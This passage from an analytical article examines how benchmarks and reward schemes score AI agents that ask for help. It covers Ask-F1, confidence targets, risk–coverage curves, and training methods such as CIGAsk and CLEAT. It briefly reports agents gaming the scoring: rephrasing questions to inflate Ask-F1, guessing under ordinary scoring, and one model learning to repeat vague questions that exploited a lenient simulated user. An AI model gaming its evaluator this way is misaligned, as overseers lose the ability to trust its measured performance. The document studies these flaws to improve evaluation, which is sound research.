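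They also prove that if the score assigns every case the same probability, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1 at any base rate. A developer who used F1 to tune an agent with such an uninformative score would end up with an agent that asks about every task, even if only 1% of tasks needed help. Its F1 would be only about 0.02, but asking less often would lower it further.

Evaluators can use a weighted version of F1 that puts more emphasis on recall. F2, for example, moves the threshold to a fifth of the best achievable F2. This works better when failures are serious, but the threshold still changes with the quality of the score it is applied to.

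### Repeated questions and Ask-F1

Ask-F1, the main score in HiL-Bench, calculates precision over questions and recall over blockers. Under Trinh and colleagues' definition, a second question about a resolved blocker still counts as relevant, so it raises precision without affecting recall.

Suppose an agent faces a task with four blockers and asks four questions. Two of them resolve one blocker each and two are irrelevant, so its precision, recall and Ask-F1 are all 50%. If it then rephrases each good question five times, 12 of its 14 questions are relevant, which raises its precision to 86% and its Ask-F1 to 63%. The score rises even though the helper's ten extra answers resolve no more blockers. Word-for-word repeats might count only once, because the formula treats the questions as a set. With recall at 50%, rephrasing can't raise Ask-F1 above 67%.

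There is little sign that this distorted the published results. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task, of which 54%, or about 2.4, were relevant. It resolved 61% of an average of four blockers, which is also about 2.4. The numbers of relevant questions and resolved blockers agree closely for all four models with published question counts, on both coding and database tasks. Either the models almost never repeated a relevant question, or the scoring program counts each blocker only once, which the formula doesn't do. Trinh and colleagues did foresee the problem when they trained their own model. They deducted points for questions about blockers it had already resolved.

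A simple fix would be to define precision as blockers resolved divided by questions asked. The repetitive agent would then have a precision of 2 in 14 and an Ask-F1 of 22%.

The helper resolves only one blocker each time the agent asks, so the rules also discourage putting several questions into one message. A person would usually prefer one message with two questions to two interruptions, but an agent that combines its questions has lower recall unless it asks again.

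### When only the finished task counts

Many benchmarks score only the result, not the agent's questions. If the agent can't ask, this rewards lucky guesses, especially when it gets several attempts. HiL-Bench counts one success in three attempts as a pass, so a robot that chose between the metal and plastic bowls at random would pass 87.5% of the time. The effect is small in HiL-Bench because its blockers are hard to guess, but a benchmark that copied the rule without selecting such blockers would give a lot of credit for luck.

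If requests carry no penalty and the answers are always right, an agent scored only on the result does best by asking about everything. Matsnev's measure of task success, for example, deducts nothing for a request.

Real helpers sometimes give wrong answers, and a wrong answer to an unnecessary question can make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have got right. The table uses the same 1,000 decisions to compare a perfect helper with one that is wrong one time in ten. It assumes that the agent always follows the answer and fails when the answer is wrong.

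| Policy | Requests | Failures with a perfect helper | Failures if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| High threshold | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| Middle threshold | 160 | 30 | 46 |
| Low threshold | 360 | 10 | 46 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

More asking always means fewer failures when the helper is perfect. With the fallible helper, always asking is no better than never asking, and the low threshold leads to as many failures as the middle one despite 200 extra requests. A benchmark with a perfect simulated helper would therefore rank these policies wrongly, even ignoring the time that requests take.

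Simulated helpers can also make asking look less useful than it is. The HiL-Bench helper rejects broad questions and even some relevant ones. A colleague asked "What did you mean by quick pit stops, roughly?" would probably explain. The bias therefore depends on how the helper works, and testing some of the same tasks with real people would be the most direct way to measure it.

Scoring results and scoring questions can produce different rankings. In the full HiL-Bench results, GLM-5.1 solved 21% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20%, but their Ask-F1 scores were 30% and 43%. GPT-5.3-Codex solved the fewest tasks of the ten models, at 4%, yet its Ask-F1 of 28% was higher than those of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax M2.5, which solved about twice as many. On their leaderboard, Trinh and colleagues explain the difference between GLM and Gemini by saying that GLM asks fewer questions and makes better use of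 the answers. The published rates don't fit the claim that GLM asks fewer questions. To resolve 55% of the blockers in the database tasks with a precision of 21%, it must have asked about ten questions per task, compared with 6.6 for Gemini.

### Giving credit for not guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models learn to guess when unsure because ordinary scoring rewards it. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining, including SWE-bench, which scores an agent's changes to a program by whether they pass a set of tests. The tenth gave partial credit, though its grading instructions may still score "I don't know"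 lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t)

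This is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*, so a model that follows the instruction also gets the best expected score. (The paper gives the penalty for a target of 75% as 2 points, but the formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| Confidence target | Penalty per wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
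|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

For an agent, the target determines how much worse a failure is than a request. If asking earns 0, a target of 90% means that the agent should ask when its chance of failure is above 10%. Under the cost rule, this threshold means that a failure is ten times as bad as a request.

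Some school exams have long used penalties of this kind, as have earlier tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that developers already compete on to use them too, and to state the target in the instructions. They argue that if the penalty is secret, no model will be best in general unless it is always right, because the size of the penalty determines whether a bold or a cautious model scores higher. If the instructions state the target, one model can adapt to it and score best at every target. An evaluator can then also check whether the model declines more often as the target rises.

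One objection is that a model may estimate its uncertainty well and still fail to apply the target properly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this with Gemma 27B. Without a stated target, the model answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When given a target, it put too little weight on its confidence, so a 1-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the target. A model can therefore score low under this scheme because it estimates its uncertainty poorly or because it uses the estimate poorly, and these problems need different remedies.

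Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad. They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the user and the application. Another limit they raise is that a model can express doubt in other ways, such as hedging or asking a question.

The last of these matters most for agents. "I don't know" always earns zero, but an agent that asks the right question may go on to complete the task, and scoring the question as a refusal would give it no credit for that. Their theory also doesn't cover requests whose meaning depends on something left unsaid, where an agent should ask. They give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Confidence targets correct the bias towards guessing, but an agent benchmark would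 also have to score what happens after the question and deduct something for asking it.

### One threshold or the whole curve

All these measures describe the agent's performance only at the threshold it uses. An evaluator who has the agent's uncertainty scores can compare every threshold with a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases that the agent handles alone, which is 100% minus the help rate. Selective risk is the share of those cases that it gets wrong. The table below gives the points on the curve for the 1,000 decisions. The last column shows the same errors as a share of all cases.

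| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| High | 94% | 6.4% | 6% |
| Middle | 84% | 3.6% | 3% |
| Low | 64% | 1.6% | 1% |

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC is misleading, but *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still calls it a popular summary.

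The complaint concerns the denominator of selective risk, which is the number of cases the agent handles alone. At low coverage this number is small, so a single confident mistake makes the risk very high, and the mistake is counted again at every higher level of coverage. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions, ranked from most to least confident. An error in first place adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/20, or about 3.6, to the sum that AURC averages. An error in second place adds about 2.6, and one in last place adds only 0.05.

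AURC can therefore rank an agent that makes more mistakes above one that makes fewer. An agent whose only error is its most confident action has an AURC of 0.18. An agent whose four errors are its ninth to twelfth most confident actions has a better AURC of 0.14, even though it makes four times as many mistakes when both agents always act without asking.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all cases at every threshold, as in the last column of the table, and taking the area under that curve instead. They call it AUGRC. It is the average share of cases that are missed failures, taken over all levels of coverage. The agent with one error now scores 0.05 and the agent with four errors 0.105, so the order reverses. For errors that are simply right or wrong, the new area depends only on the agent's accuracy and on how well its score ranks failures above successes:

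AUGRC = (1 − ROC-AUC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For the 1,000 decisions, with an accuracy of 90% and a ROC-AUC of about 0.87, this gives 1.7%. A worthless score would give 5%.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six collections of images, and the choice of metric changed the top three methods on five of them. In one comparison, AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking, because the other method had made a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Tests of asking could have the same problem, since evaluators often disagree about whether a task needed a question.

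I would not conclude from this that confident errors deserve no extra weight.

If an agent will act alone only on the 10% of cases where it is most confident, the agent that gets its most confident case wrong is the worse choice.

Raw areas under the curve are also hard to compare between tests, because they depend on the model and the data. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes rescaling the area so that a random ranking sits at one end of the scale and a perfect ranking at the other. Traub and colleagues had already objected that rescaling AURC doesn't change how it weights errors.

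AUGRC has limits too. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on predictions about rare diseases, points out that two confidence scores for the same predictor share the same accuracy, so AUGRC must rank them as ROC-AUC does and adds nothing as a second check. In one of the paper's comparisons, one score did better over the whole curve, while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a single operating point, though neither difference was clear enough to establish which score was better.

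Curves that count errors also leave out how much harm each error does. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every level of coverage and still differ in the harm they do. For example, two agents might each rank their actions from most to least confident and get the third and twelfth wrong. The first agent overwrites a backup in third place and misnames a file in twelfth, and the second does the reverse. Their curves are identical, but at any threshold between those two places, only the first agent overwrites the backup. The paper also proves that AURC can give a better score to the system whose errors do more harm.

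Finally, a curve describes the score but not the threshold the agent uses. An agent could rank its actions almost perfectly and still never ask for help. Evaluators therefore need the curve to compare scores, and the results at the agent's own threshold to judge its behaviour.

### What a fair report should state

Summary figures leave readers with little to check. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page, for example, compares how reliably 23 models decline unanswerable or incomplete questions, but the available data consist of F1, precision and recall, without a record of individual answers. Readers can't see which questions a model wrongly declined or try a different threshold. A fair report on when an agent asks should include:

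- what counts as a needed request, and whether the figures count questions, steps or whole tasks
- the base rate in the test, and the one the evaluator expects in ordinary use
- the number of cases in each of the four outcomes, so that readers can choose their own denominator
- the scores of agents that always ask, never ask, and ask at random as often as the tested agent
- the total cost at several ratios between the harm of a failure and the burden of a request
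- who or what answered the questions, how often the answers were wrong, and how the scoring treats repeated or combined questions
- how many attempts the agent had, and how the evaluator chose its threshold
- the uncertainty score and outcome for each case, where the agent produces a score

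## Training agents to ask at the right time

Besides writing a threshold into a program or prompt, developers can train a model to ask at the right time. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned higher rewards. If only finished tasks earn a reward, guessing often increases the model's reward, just as it raises scores on most benchmarks. Several research groups have therefore rewarded requests for help.

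### The threshold inside a reward

Trinh and colleagues trained a model on HiL-Bench tasks, each of which hides three to five blockers. Every question about a blocker earned 0.3, and every question that was irrelevant or concerned a blocker already resolved lost 0.1. If a question has a probability *q* of being relevant, its expected reward is

0.3q − 0.1(1 − q)

This is above zero when *q* is above 25%, so a model that maximised this reward would ask whenever a question had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Nobody wrote that threshold into the training.

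At the end of each task, the model also received the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, each new one adds 0.25, so a question that finds a new blocker is worth 0.55 in total. Asking then pays when

q > 0.1 ÷ (0.55 + 0.1)

or about 15%. The threshold is about 14% with three blockers and 17% with five. Under the cost rule, 15% means treating a missed blocker as 6.5 times as bad as a question.

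This reward penalizes unnecessary questions only lightly. A model that found all four blockers would earn 2.2, so it could ask 22 irrelevant questions before its reward fell to that of a model that never asked. Raising the penalty for each one from 0.1 to 0.55 would move the threshold for asking to 50%.

Trinh and colleagues rewarded each question separately and gave no reward for solving the task. They did not use Ask-F1, the benchmark's own score, as the reward because a single score for the whole task gives a model little indication of which questions were good.

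### What the training changed

Trinh and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision and recall rose in both domains, and the models solved more tasks. Scale AI reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks. Lowering the threshold for asking normally raises recall but lowers precision, so a rise in both suggests that the models became better at choosing their questions.

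Each copy also improved, though less, on the kind of task it had not trained on. Trinh and colleagues conclude that asking for help is a general skill and that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone.

The experiment is too small and too uniform to support so broad a claim. Its thirty tasks contain about 113 blockers, which is enough to detect a gain of 28 points but not to measure a small one, and a single task changes the success rate by 3.3 points. The two domains also share more than the need to ask. In both, the models ran in the same program and asked the same simulated helper, which rejects broad questions, and every task had at least three blockers. A model could improve in both domains just by learning that these tasks always have gaps and that this helper answers only narrow questions. A stronger test would use a different helper and include many tasks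 with no blockers, where the right number of questions is zero.

### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models on question collections that also include complete questions. In their main collection, which covers financial tables, 16% of the questions are ambiguous. For example, a user asks for the operating loss carryforward, but the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. GPT-4o played the user and had access to the intended year.

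Their method, CIGAsk, rewards accurate final answers and adds two further rewards. The first is for asking at the right time:

| | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous question** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear question** | −0.3 | 0 |

If a question has a probability *p* of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) on average and not asking earns −0.3*p*. Asking is therefore better when *p* is above one third. If answering a clear question directly also earned 0.3, the threshold would be 50%. Doubling all four values would not change the threshold; it would only give this reward more weight relative to the others. In practice the threshold is less exact, because the training algorithm rescales rewards across the five attempts at each question, which can push the threshold towards 50%.

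The second reward is for asking a useful question. A copy of the model that does not change during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, within set limits. If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. The agent gets little reward for requesting "more context" if the user just repeats the question, but it can learn the year by asking which period the user means.

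Li and colleagues then removed each reward in turn. The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 financial questions. Answer quality is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Extra rewards | Recall | False-alarm rate | Answer quality | Answer quality after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Only what to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
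| Only when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |

Without the reward for when to ask, recall falls from 87% to 17%, but the false-alarm rate also falls, from 26% to under 4%. The first three rows could all be points on one ROC curve, so this reward may mainly have lowered the model's threshold for asking. It did improve the questions in one respect, since about twice as large a share of them failed without it, often because the model asked something and then answered for itself without waiting.

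The full training made the model better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, not just more willing to ask. When Li and colleagues only prompted the same model to choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on about 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. The fully trained model answered fewer ambiguous questions without asking and made fewer needless requests on clear ones.

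Most of its requests were still unnecessary. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, it made about 273 needed requests and 426 unnecessary ones, a precision of 39%. The same training worked much better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which reached a recall of 81% with a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, or a precision of about 83% under the same assumption. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the model rather than chance.

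### Rewarding information and limiting questions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch another agent and decide when to question the user. The model's reward is the increase in the average log-probability per token that it assigns to a written description of the user's goal. They tested the model on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

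In one example, a customer wants to exchange some trainers and pay with a gift card. Asking how the customer wants to pay earned a reward of 0.65, and asking whether they still wanted the exchange lost 0.05. Because not asking always earns zero and the reward doesn't account for the user's time, the model gets the most reward by asking whenever it expects to gain any information.

Even so, training reduced the number of questions the model asked from 4.2 per task to 1.3. The agent's average success rate was 15.4% with no questions, 14.9% with the untrained model and 17.8% with the trained one. These differences are small, but the trained model improved the average for each of the five agents the researchers paired it with, and the average across all five rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%.

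Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions per task. The success rate was about 15% when they allowed no questions and no higher when they allowed two. It rose to over 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. Once the limit exceeded 16 questions, the agent needed more steps and succeeded no more often. The researchers think too many questions clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

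The exact shape of this curve is uncertain because the test had only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. When the simulated user gave every detail at the start, the agent succeeded on only 18% of tasks, so missing information explains few of its failures. Oddly, the agent did better at the curve's peak, with a moderate budget of questions, than when it had every detail from the start. Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent handles details better when they arrive one at a time, but chance or differences between the two tests could also explain the result.

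### Comparing runs with and without a question

Deng and colleagues' reward counts any information about the user's goal, even if it would not change what the agent does. In an example from *CLEAT*, two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times, so asking which airline the user prefers does not help the agent choose between them.

CLEAT therefore trains on each question's effect on the result, which REVOIR estimates by simulating replies. From the same point in a task, the agent continues several times after asking a chosen question and several times without having to ask it. The question's value is the average score of the first set of runs minus that of the second. A second, much smaller model learns to predict this value. After training, the agent asks whenever the predicted value is above zero.

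The value of a question can change as the agent improves, because the agent may get better at using the answer or at managing without it. When the researchers stopped updating the predictor during the agent's training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six test settings. They subtract a penalty for asking only where the benchmark specifies one. Elsewhere, the agent should ask whenever it expects even a tiny gain, unless questions use up turns it needs for the task.

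On IN3, a collection of vague and complete instructions, CLEAT asked for help on 85.6% of the vague ones, while an agent that always asked would reach 100%. CLEAT decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, compared with 66% for the same model without training and 77% for the best rival method. The share of vague instructions affects how good these results are. If half were vague, CLEAT would have asked needlessly on about 18% of the complete ones. If nine in ten were vague, it would have done so on about 31%, and an agent that always asked would have beaten it by deciding correctly on 90% of all instructions. If most of the instructions were vague, part of CLEAT's lead could come from asking more often.

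The researchers also compared CLEAT with their own version of Deng and colleagues' information reward. On shop tasks from a newer edition of τ-Bench, an agent trained with the information reward succeeded 18% of the time, the untrained agent 21% and CLEAT 33%. This supports rewarding better results rather than information, although Deng and colleagues' original method trained a separate model to ask the questions and left the agent unchanged.

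### A robot that learned when to call its operator

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a trained policy with real people. Their robot explores unfamiliar terrain while a remote operator watches a map. If the robot gets stuck, the operator can place a waypoint to guide it out.

The policy learned from 134 recorded missions in simulation when to send an alert. It also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. An alert that led to useful help earned between 6 and 11 points. The robot lost 1 point if the help achieved nothing, or if nobody responded and it made progress anyway. If the operator always responds and we count only these immediate rewards, an alert is worth sending when help has at least a one-in-seven chance of being useful.

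The researchers compared this policy with three others in simulation. A threshold rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. A score-based rule sent one when predicted progress was low and predicted helpfulness was high. The third policy, LinUCB, chose the option with the higher estimated immediate reward, after adding a bonus for uncertainty. The table shows the results with simulated expert operators. The alert counts are approximate because they come from dividing the two averages.

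| Policy | Area explored | Area per alert | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 199 m² | 8.3 m² | 24 |
| Score-based rule | 219 m² | 14.6 m² | 15 |
| LinUCB | 224 m² | 16.8 m² | 13 |
| Learned policy | 232 m² | 21.1 m² | 11 |

The score-based rule achieved about three-fifths of the gain in area and more than two-thirds of the reduction in alerts. Much of the improvement therefore came from better predictions, including predictions of whether help would work, which the simple rule does not use. The learned policy also did best with simulated novices.

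Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors. Each did three ten-minute sessions, in random order, while also checking objects the robot had detected.

| | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
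| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

These averages imply that alerts that did not lead to useful help fell from about nine per session to four, while alerts that did fell only from about eight to seven. The researchers did not count missed failures, so the learned policy may have missed some moments when the robot needed help. But the robot explored 14% more ground than with the threshold rule, so any misses did not outweigh the benefits.

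People reported a lower workload in the session with the learned policy than in the other two. They trusted the robot slightly more with the threshold rule, though this difference could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people find an alert easier to understand when the robot has visibly stopped. If so, a developer may have to accept some badly timed alerts to make them predictable for the operator.

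### Fewer errors or a different trade-off

CIGAsk has the clearest evidence of reducing both needless requests and missed failures, because Li and colleagues report recall and the false-alarm rate for the trained model and the same model with only a prompt. HiL-Bench's reward improved precision and recall, but all the tasks required questions. CLEAT, Deng and colleagues' model and the robot have good overall results, but without separate figures for the two errors. Some rewards mainly reduce one error while increasing the other. CIGAsk's reward for when to ask seems to do this, as does Igbinedion and Karaman's penalty for asking, which led to fewer requests but more failures.

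All the gains for language models come from experiments with simulated users, and a model can learn to exploit the user it trains with. In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, the simulated user answered vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its goal, so the model learned to ask them repeatedly. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user that answered such questions with "No, that's all."

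Unreliable answers during training also do harm. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's recall fell from 87% to 46%. The smaller model's answer matched the user's intended meaning in only one of the eight ambiguous questions checked. Real people know what they want better than the smaller model did, but they can also misunderstand a question or change their minds.

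CLEAT would be especially hard to train with real people, because it needs the same user to continue from the same point several times, as if the earlier attempts had not happened. The robot's policy also learned in simulation and still worked with real operators, but the operators only had to decide whether and where to place a waypoint, and never had to explain what they wanted.
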